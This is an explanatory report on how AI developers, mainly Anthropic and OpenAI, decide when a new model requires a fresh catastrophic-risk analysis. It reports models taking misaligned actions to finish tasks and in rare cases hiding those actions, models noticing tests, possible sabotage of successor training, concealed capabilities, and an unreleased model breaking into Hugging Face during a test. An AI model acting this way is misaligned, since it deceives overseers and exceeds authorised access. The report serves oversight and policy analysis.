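# How AI developers report that a new model changes earlier assessments of catastrophic risk

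## The documents in which developers report catastrophic risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish several kinds of document about the harm those models could do. Some accompany a new model and report its test results, while others come out every few months and assess a company's models together. All of them go out of date quickly, because a developer may release a stronger model within weeks. Readers then have to work out which of the earlier conclusions still hold.

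Within two months of its publication in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) no longer covered the company's most capable model. That model had been Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic concluded in the report that the risk of a catastrophe from it automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began a formal review of that conclusion on March 6. On April 7, with the review still under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in the accompanying system card as its most capable model to date, with a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. METR finished its review on April 27. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the published evidence was too weak to establish it. A footnote in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Risk Report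 and the review made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Mythos Preview.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk here means the most severe harm that advanced AI might cause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and otherwise uses the term in its ordinary sense. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, defines the term with specific thresholds. Most of Anthropic's analysis covers three areas.

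The documents cover two risks from chemical and biological weapons. In the first, a model helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. In the second, a model helps a well-funded team develop a new agent that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

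Misalignment in high-stakes settings concerns harm that no human user intends. A misaligned model acts on goals its developers did not intend, and the danger grows with the access people give it. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model that writes code and analyses data could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The company includes both inadvertent damage and deliberate sabotage in this risk.

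Automated AI research is the use of models to replace the people who develop AI or dramatically speed up their work. Anthropic tests for this before it tests for automation in fields such as energy or weapons development, partly because AI systems are already strong at AI research and partly because faster AI progress could bring all the other threats sooner.

These lists change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now thought such risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. A threat's absence from a Risk Report does not show that the developer found the threat to be small.

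### Terms used in assessing risk

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards or analyse the risk more fully. One such threshold is the ability to help people with undergraduate training make weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters that block dangerous requests, checks on users exempted from them, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

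Propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, and it can differ between two equally capable models. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and that earlier versions of it had, in rare cases, actively tried to hide what they were doing. The company did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful acts. It still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

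Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model with given abilities and tendencies. Anthropic later released a single model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. According to the system card that covers both, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra blocks on tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. A test of the underlying model's biology knowledge would therefore be little help in judging the risk from either product without information about who could use it and what it would refuse.

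Absolute risk is the risk that a developer's models pose with its safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other developers' models already pose. For example, if a model gives an amateur real help with a nerve agent despite its filters, and three rival models give the same help, the model's absolute risk is serious but its marginal risk is close to zero, because the amateur could use a rival model instead. Each of the four developers could correctly claim that its own model's marginal risk is close to zero.

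Anthropic's policy places two checks on this marginal argument. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is limited. And if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. In the policy, "absolute" risk means one company's leftover risk, but in the February Risk Report it meant the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

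### Who writes what, and when

Developers write all of these documents themselves. The documents differ mainly in how much they cover and in what prompts their publication.

| Document | Author | When it appears | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Ahead of the models it governs, with frequent revisions | Threats, capability thresholds, planned safeguards, promises about reporting |
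| System card, or model card | The developer | With a model | That model's test results, behaviour and safeguards |
| Risk Report | Anthropic | Every three to six months | Threats, evidence and safeguards across the company's models, the level of risk, the reasons for continuing |
| Transparency report | Developers under California's SB 53 | With a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model and, from large developers, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments |

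In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained machine-learning model and report its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Developers of large language models now publish much longer versions, which several of them call system cards.

Modern system cards cover much more than catastrophic risk. The one for Mythos Preview includes tests of cybersecurity skill and long assessments of the model's alignment and welfare. A system card's conclusion about catastrophic risk may rest on a comparison with an earlier model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of ability beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk from its deployment remained low with current safeguards. To check the comparison, a reader has to consult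 what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview. A developer can also include its legally required transparency report in a voluntary system card.

A developer's safety framework sets out promises that readers can check its other documents against. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar ones. These promises can change. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's (2026) notes on the May revision list a new threshold for novel weapons and a changed approach to off-cycle updates, which are analyses of single models due between Risk Reports. Anyone judging whether the company met its reporting promises for a particular model needs the version in force at the time.

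Risk Reports are the widest in scope. Anthropic's own specialists draft them, often drawing heavily on the system cards, and the company publishes a version with some passages removed. In the February report Anthropic described three ways in which it went further than a system card. It covered safeguards such as security controls along with the properties of the models. It assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff could use. And it gave a level of risk for each threat:

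- for sabotage by AI models, very low but not negligible
- for automated research, very low
- for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, very low but not negligible
- for help with novel ones, low, with substantial uncertainty

Each of these ratings is a judgement about abilities, tendencies and safeguards taken together, rather than the result of a single test. A new model can therefore change a rating in more than one way.

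Every Risk Report also has a coverage date, and it describes the company's models as they were on that day. Under the current policy, the coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of July 15. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* pointed out that this was before the release of Claude Opus 5, so even a newly published report may leave out a model that people are already using or about to use.

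### The move to periodic Risk Reports

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy relied on if-then promises. If a model passed a set level of ability, the company would put matching safeguards in place, and the policy implied that it would pause development if it could not. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such long studies end.

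A verdict of "passed" or "not passed" at each launch suits that situation badly. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could commit the company to very costly safeguards or to a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's justifications for the change. A report that describes the level of risk removes some of that pressure.

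Anthropic had already experimented with longer written assessments. It called its Safeguards Report of May 2025 a "proto-Risk Report" and found it useful for understanding the risks and explaining them to the public. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that one, because it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating research. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which set a schedule for this kind of analysis and stated that Risk Reports, unlike system cards, would not accompany each release.

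The policy gives little explicit argument for reporting on a schedule rather than at each launch. Anthropic notes that it will probably analyse similar models together to avoid repetition. The scope of the reports also supports a schedule, since they cover security and rules for internal use, which apply across the company and need not change with each new model. Up to six months can pass between full assessments, so the latest one may predate the newest models. Anthropic relies on off-cycle updates to fill this gap.

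Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, thought that the reports add to system cards by assessing both overall and marginal risk and by giving the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. They wrote that in early 2026 no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way. They also welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any public release.

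Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They argued that stopping work would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and that the public and governments would not respond the same way to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and goes ahead anyway. They viewed the policy more favorably on closer reading, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest account to a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

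That objection matters most when the news is bad, and Anthropic has since published one less favourable rating. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August Risk Report. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the new rating and attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Because Anthropic had already disclosed those incidents, the change is only weak evidence of how it would rate a danger that nobody outside the company could see.

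## How Anthropic decides that a new model needs a new risk analysis

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports several months apart, so it must decide which models released in between need their own analysis. Under its current rule, a released model needs one if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. Anthropic had previously tried a long list of conditions, and then a comparison with one named model. Each would have caught changes that the current rule misses.

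### The conditions in the 2025 pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). The company rated this risk very low but not negligible. Its safety policy did not yet require such a report, and the company presented this one as practice for obligations that might come later (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

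Anthropic gave three reasons for the rating: Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out complicated plans without leaving traces, Anthropic had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals, and monitoring and security limited what the model could do. A large change in any of these could raise the risk substantially. Anthropic therefore ended the main text with 13 claims on which the rating depended and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each.

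Some of the examples concerned ability. The rating would come into doubt if a new model's reasoning improved on Opus 4's by at least as much as leading models had improved in three months of early 2025. The same would be true if Anthropic trained a model with five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last model the report covered, because the argument depended on progress coming in small steps. An unexplained drop in ability could also count. If a model's skill at risky tasks peaked early in training and then slowly fell, Anthropic expected to investigate whether the model was hiding what it could do.

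Anthropic also expected nearly every new model to need at least a partial repeat of the alignment tests, because even a small amount of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model acts, can alter its alignment. It exempted only patches that used less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and that it did not expect to change the model's alignment.

The rest concerned the setting in which a model worked, such as a risky use that fewer than 25 technical staff could properly observe, a critical safety task that models did almost alone, or a major government that relied heavily on a language model for important decisions. New research could also matter, such as an experiment in which a deliberately misaligned model passed the full set of alignment tests. Any of these could undermine the rating for Opus 4 even without a new model.

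Anthropic worked through the list for Claude Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4. It ran a lighter set of alignment tests, found no major new concerns and concluded that the report covered the new model. For six of the 13 claims, it noted only that the release changed nothing. Anthropic decided that the report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gave only the second reason. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the report covered Opus 4.1, but wanted Anthropic to state more clearly which evidence would change the conclusion.

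The first assessment took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before finishing the report, so it did not cover those two models when it appeared. Checking Opus 4.1 against the list took much less work, requiring only a table and some tests that Anthropic had run before the release anyway.

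### The promise made with Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage reports for stronger models. The policy then in force required a full argument about misalignment only for models past its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic said the assessments needed to rule out that a model had passed this threshold were more subjective than it would like. The promise made ruling this out less important, because staff only had to decide whether a new model was better than Opus 4.5, rather than how close it was to a loosely defined level of ability.

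Anthropic worded the promise in two ways. Its notes on the policy refer to models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 quotes that model's system card, where the promise covers all future frontier models "exceeding" those capabilities. A model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 would need a report under the system card's wording, but perhaps not under the notes' wording. The difference didn't matter for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic wrote the report.

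The promise covered sabotage but not weapons, and it did not apply to Opus 4.5 itself. But Anthropic would compare every later model with Opus 4.5, so a long run of small improvements would eventually add up. The off-cycle rule in the current policy covers more kinds of risk but has no fixed point of comparison.

### The rule in versions 3.0 and 3.4

Anthropic's rule for when a new model needs a new risk analysis is in section 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, covered released models in a single sentence. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, keeps most of that sentence but changes the baseline and the content of the update. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

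| Part of the rule | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Anthropic publicly deploys a model | The same |
| Who decides | Anthropic | The same |
| Size of the gain | "Significantly more capable" | The same |
| Baseline | The models in the most recent Risk Report | All models for which Anthropic has publicly analysed the relevant risks |
| What Anthropic publishes | A discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities affect or change the analysis in the Risk Report | An analysis of the model's relevant risks, with the effect on earlier analyses only as an example of what it might contain |
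| Where | In the system card or elsewhere | Not specified |

Neither version defines public deployment. A model on general sale clearly counts, but one that only selected partners can use, such as Claude Mythos 5, might not. Models that only Anthropic's staff can use come under a separate rule with a 30-day deadline. For publicly deployed models, Anthropic sets no number of days but promises the analysis "when" it deploys the model, which suggests that the two should appear together.

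Version 3.4 of the policy lists risks from weapons, misalignment and automated research, joined by "or". Read literally, this means a model enters the baseline once Anthropic has publicly analysed any one of these risks. A system card that discussed misalignment at length but not weapons would be enough. Anthropic may not intend this, and its system cards usually cover more than one of the three. Still, the policy sets no minimum for how thorough the analysis must be.

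The baseline can also include models that the public has never used. The August 2026 Risk Report focused mostly on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Axios described as stronger. If Anthropic now released a model with capabilities between those two, the rule would not require an update, even if the new model were much more capable than any available outside the company. Version 3.0 would have had the same effect, because its baseline included every model in the latest Risk Report. This matters most for misuse, because an analysis of how a model behaves when Anthropic's staff use it reveals little about what outsiders could do with a similar model.

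The last change is to what the update must contain. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to explain which parts of the Risk Report the new model affected, while version 3.4 allows a standalone analysis. Even an excellent standalone analysis might leave readers to work out for themselves whether the last Risk Report is still valid.

Anthropic made these changes in version 3.3, on May 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, still had the wording of version 3.0 for released models. The changelog entry for version 3.3 describes the approach to off-cycle updates only as refined, without giving reasons or mentioning the baseline. The entries for versions 3.2 and 3.4 do not mention off-cycle updates. In the August Risk Report, the headings in the section on policy changes since the previous report cover the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons,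 coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review, but not off-cycle updates. A reader would probably have to compare the two versions of section 3.1 to notice the change.

### How small gains can add up

An invented example shows the effect of the new baseline. Suppose a Risk Report covers a model that scores 150 on some overall scale of capability, and Anthropic counts a gain of 10 points as significant. The policy contains no such scale or threshold. Before the next Risk Report, Anthropic releases models that score 157, 164 and 171, each with a system card that analyses its catastrophic risks.

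| New model's score | Gain over the Risk Report's model | Update due under version 3.0? | Gain over the best model already analysed | Update due under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 7 | No | 7 | No |
| 164 | 14 | Yes | 7 | No |
| 171 | 21 | Yes | 7 | No |

Under version 3.0, Anthropic compares every release with the model that scored 150, so the small gains accumulate. It must provide an update for the model at 164 and another for the model at 171. Under version 3.4, the baseline moves to 157 with the first new model's card and to 164 with the next one's. Each release is only 7 points better than the last, so Anthropic never has to provide an update, even though its models have improved by 21 points in total, more than twice the gain it considers significant.

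The result depends on what the cards contain. If the card for the model at 157 had left out all three kinds of risk, the baseline would have stayed at 150, and the model at 164 would have triggered an update. Every model in the latest Risk Report also counts as publicly analysed, so the version 3.4 baseline is always at least as high as the version 3.0 one. If Anthropic applies the same standard of significance, any model that triggers an update under version 3.4 would also have triggered one under version 3.0.

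Anthropic can fairly reply that every model in the example has a public risk analysis, and that under version 3.0 the extra discussion could have gone into the same system cards. Under the older rule, the update for the model at 171 would also have repeated much of the update for the model at 164. On this view, the rule exists to make sure that Anthropic analyses a large jump in ability, so it is not needed when the system cards are thorough.

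A comparison with the most recent model can also be good evidence. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it resembled Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs. This argument works only if the difference between the models is small. Anthropic warned that it could not use the same reasoning to show in advance that all its future models would be safe.

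Even so, readers lose the explicit comparison with the Risk Report. Some claims in a risk assessment depend on limits to what a model can do, and a series of small gains can make those claims false. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so limited at hidden reasoning and at long, complex plans that it would struggle to do ambitious harm with the company's safeguards in place. If three later models each got slightly better at both, each system card could accurately report a modest improvement on the previous model, and the original claim could still be false by the third. Version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to explain how each new model affected its earlier analysis. Under version 3.4, readers may have to work this out themselves by comparing the system cards.

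The pilot report used both kinds of comparison to deal with this problem. It measured improvements in reasoning against Opus 4, so that the total of many small gains would show, and it measured the growth in training against the previous model it covered, so that a sudden jump would stand out. A rule for off-cycle updates could also use both comparisons.

The periodic Risk Reports limit how long the drift can last, because each new report must cover all the models that Anthropic has publicly deployed by the report's coverage date. But given the permitted gaps, a model that Anthropic releases just after a coverage date could go about seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it.

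### Changes that do not trigger an update

The rule for released models depends only on capability, so a change in a model's propensities cannot trigger an update under version 3.0 or version 3.4. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to discuss propensities in an update, and version 3.4 gives them as an example of what to discuss. If Anthropic released a model that was no more capable than its predecessor but much more willing to deceive users, the rule would not require a new analysis.

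Anthropic expected in the pilot report that even light fine-tuning could change a model's alignment, and it left Haiku 4.5 out of that report because of how the model behaved. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic noted that alignment could change substantially between two models without a substantial gain in ability or any change in training practices, for instance if someone had tampered with the training data. It had measures against such tampering but could not rule it out.

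The 30-day rule for internal models fills part of this gap, because it is triggered by risk rather than capability. Anthropic usually gives new frontier models to its own staff before releasing them, so a badly behaved model might prompt an analysis at that stage. But the internal rule covers only misalignment and automated research. A new model that was equally capable but more willing to help with a biological weapon would trigger neither rule.

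Weaker safeguards do not trigger an update either, though Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report. New evidence about an existing model also does not trigger an update. For example, a finding that a model could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's alignment tests would undermine the published assessment of every model that had passed those tests. The pilot report listed this kind of finding as a reason to doubt its conclusions. Section 3.1 does not mention such findings, so Anthropic could wait until the next Risk Report to address one.

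The rule is also unclear about models that improve in only one field. A model might be no better than its predecessor overall but much better at designing viruses. It would trigger an update if "more capable" refers to the abilities behind each threat, but not if it refers to general ability. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the policy does not settle the question.

Anthropic can still publish more than it has promised. Its system cards often describe bad behaviour at length, as did its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Readers who learn this way that a model's behaviour has changed are relying on the company's usual practice, which it can change without breaking the rule.

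### Who decides what is significant

Anthropic alone decides whether a model is significantly more capable. Version 3.4 of its policy defines "significantly redacted" and explains in detail what doubling the rate of AI progress means, but it gives no benchmark, margin or method for judging whether a gain in capability is significant. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

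Anthropic's experience with numerical thresholds helps explain why it doesn't set one here. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Anthropic lengthened that interval from three months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In its notes on the revision, Anthropic said it had finished its latest tests three days late under the old interval, and that the delay had improved their quality.

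Other precise requirements had caused trouble. Anthropic had said that its tests would leave a buffer, so that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale, but it later found that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. A fixed score for off-cycle updates could fail in the same ways. Models might reach the top of the scale, or improve on it for reasons that have little to do with weapons or sabotage.

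A looser rule can also save work that would add little. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer could cover a broad category of models with one analysis instead of writing a new one for every release. The pilot report took six months, so a developer would have good reason not to repeat a full assessment for each small improvement.

These arguments are stronger against setting a rigid number than against having any public standard. An off-cycle update can be much shorter than a Risk Report, and could be a few pages in a system card that Anthropic is writing anyway. For a Risk Report, Anthropic promises to assess each threat, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, seek internal criticism and have the chief executive approve the result, but it promises none of this for an off-cycle update. Publishing an update that turned out to be unnecessary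 would therefore take little work. If Anthropic skipped a necessary one, readers could be relying on an outdated assessment for months.

Critics of the policy worry about a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic judges itself, and the off-cycle rule is a clear case of this. The company has to decide around the time of a launch whether the new model needs a new risk analysis, and that is when it has the least reason to want a public discussion of how the model changes the risk.

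Outsiders would also struggle to spot a bad decision. Anthropic has not promised to announce or explain a decision that a model is not significantly more capable. The policy provides for outside experts to review Risk Reports but not off-cycle updates. Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures, but not to review the substance of its decisions. Employees can report a suspected breach, but they would find it hard to prove one because "significantly more capable" is not defined.

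Some of Anthropic's own statements support the critics. It made the Opus 4.5 promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities", but deciding whether a model is significantly more capable requires that kind of assessment. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that flexible standards are a problem because developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. For the industry, it would prefer that third parties decide which developers need to provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate, but under its own rule, Anthropic itself decides whether a new model needs a new risk analysis.

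Anthropic could keep its flexibility and answer much of this criticism by explaining the decision in every system card. Each card would need to name the comparison model, describe the gain and explain why Anthropic did or did not consider it significant. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 came close to this by comparing the model with Mythos Preview. If the cards also compared each new model with the strongest one in the latest Risk Report, readers could see small gains adding up before the next report appeared.

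## What other developers report when a new model is riskier

OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure a new model mainly against fixed levels of dangerous ability, whereas Anthropic compares it with models whose risks the company has already analysed. An advantage of fixed levels is that small gains eventually add up to a higher rating. But the levels are coarse, so a model can improve a great deal without its rating changing.

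### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to such harm, one with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

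| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
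| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Two of these comparisons use a fixed date. OpenAI, for example, still compares a model's help with a biological weapon to what a novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, no matter how many capable chatbots have come out since. But Anthropic's baseline for off-cycle updates moves up with each model the company analyses.

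However, a new model can be much more capable than its predecessor and still get the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the company's new models the same cybersecurity rating. Readers had to look at the test results to see how much more dangerous the July models were.

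A higher rating does not always bring new obligations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November, as well as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High for self-improvement. But the specific safeguard that the framework requires at that level is strong security, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because of its other two ratings. The new rating gave the public some information about OpenAI's research, but may have changed little about how the company had to protect the model.

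### What prompts a new assessment at OpenAI

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
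|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment? | A new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | New models in scope; for models under the EU's AI Act, also signs that the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and a check every six months |
| What does OpenAI compare the model with? | Fixed capability thresholds and its existing internal reports | Risk tiers, and the earlier reasons for accepting the model's risk |
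| When does the public see the result? | For "major deployments", with no set number of days | In a system card or other report at launch |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Yes, if they are agents that substantially advance the frontier, or if they might pose a severe risk during development | In some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers changes that Anthropic's rule for released models leaves out. These include letting customers fine-tune an existing model, publishing its weights or adding significant new features, if the change means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework also covers a small update or a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs) if its abilities rise unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

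OpenAI does most of this work in private. Staff write a report on the model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards, and send both to the advisory group. For major deployments, a term it does not define, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. It must also describe the safeguards for models past the High threshold. It can redact or summarise any of this. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release.

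A rival's model can also lead OpenAI to disclose a change in its own safety requirements. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is OpenAI's version of the marginal-risk argument, and the headline of the news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) refers to it.

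OpenAI's newer framework resembles the approach in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding. If something later materially undermines those reasons, such as further training, a riskier use inside OpenAI's systems or a serious incident, OpenAI will reassess the model and update its Model Report as appropriate. Anthropic published its conditions, but OpenAI promises only to document them, so readers can't check a new model against them unless OpenAI publishes them too.

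OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. This check may rarely matter at the company's recent pace. OpenAI published cards for new flagship models in March, April, July, September and November 2026, so no model remained the flagship for close to six months. Further training or an incident is more likely to trigger an update.

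### Full system cards and addenda

Neither framework specifies when a release needs its own system card and when an addition to an older card is enough, but OpenAI's practice gives some idea. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, described the company's safeguards as largely the same as before. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which brought new cybersecurity safeguards, got its own card.

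In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, attached to the GPT-6 Astra card, and another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. A specialised GPT-6 Cyber model and a new image generator each got a separate card. Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a model gets an addendum or a full card. GPT-6.1 Terra got an addendum, while GPT-6.2 got a full card covering each tracked category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

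An addendum avoids repetition and makes its baseline obvious because it belongs to a particular earlier card, but it also makes the record harder to follow. The smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna first appeared in an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card 19 days after publication. A week later, the company added another appendix on its always-on agents, called dots. Someone who read the card only on launch day would have missed both appendices.

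OpenAI (2026) generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tested the Pro version separately where it thought the extra computation could affect the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate tests, provided the company correctly predicts where the two versions differ.

### How OpenAI's safety rules changed in 2026

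In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. It expected to revise the framework before any model did.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for announcing such a finding about an unreleased model, and the company said it was sharing the news to be transparent.

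On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to Astra's abilities and to a test in which a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

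OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system checks every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. Because the cutoff is a named model, OpenAI doesn't have to predict correctly whether a particular model is dangerous before monitoring it, which is where its judgement had failed. Anthropic had similarly used a named model as a cutoff when it promised to write sabotage reports for models stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

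On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards. It still cited the framework whose 2025 revision had left those safeguards unspecified. OpenAI released the model two days later. It therefore published its requirements for a Critical model in a post about one launch, rather than in a general rule beforehand.

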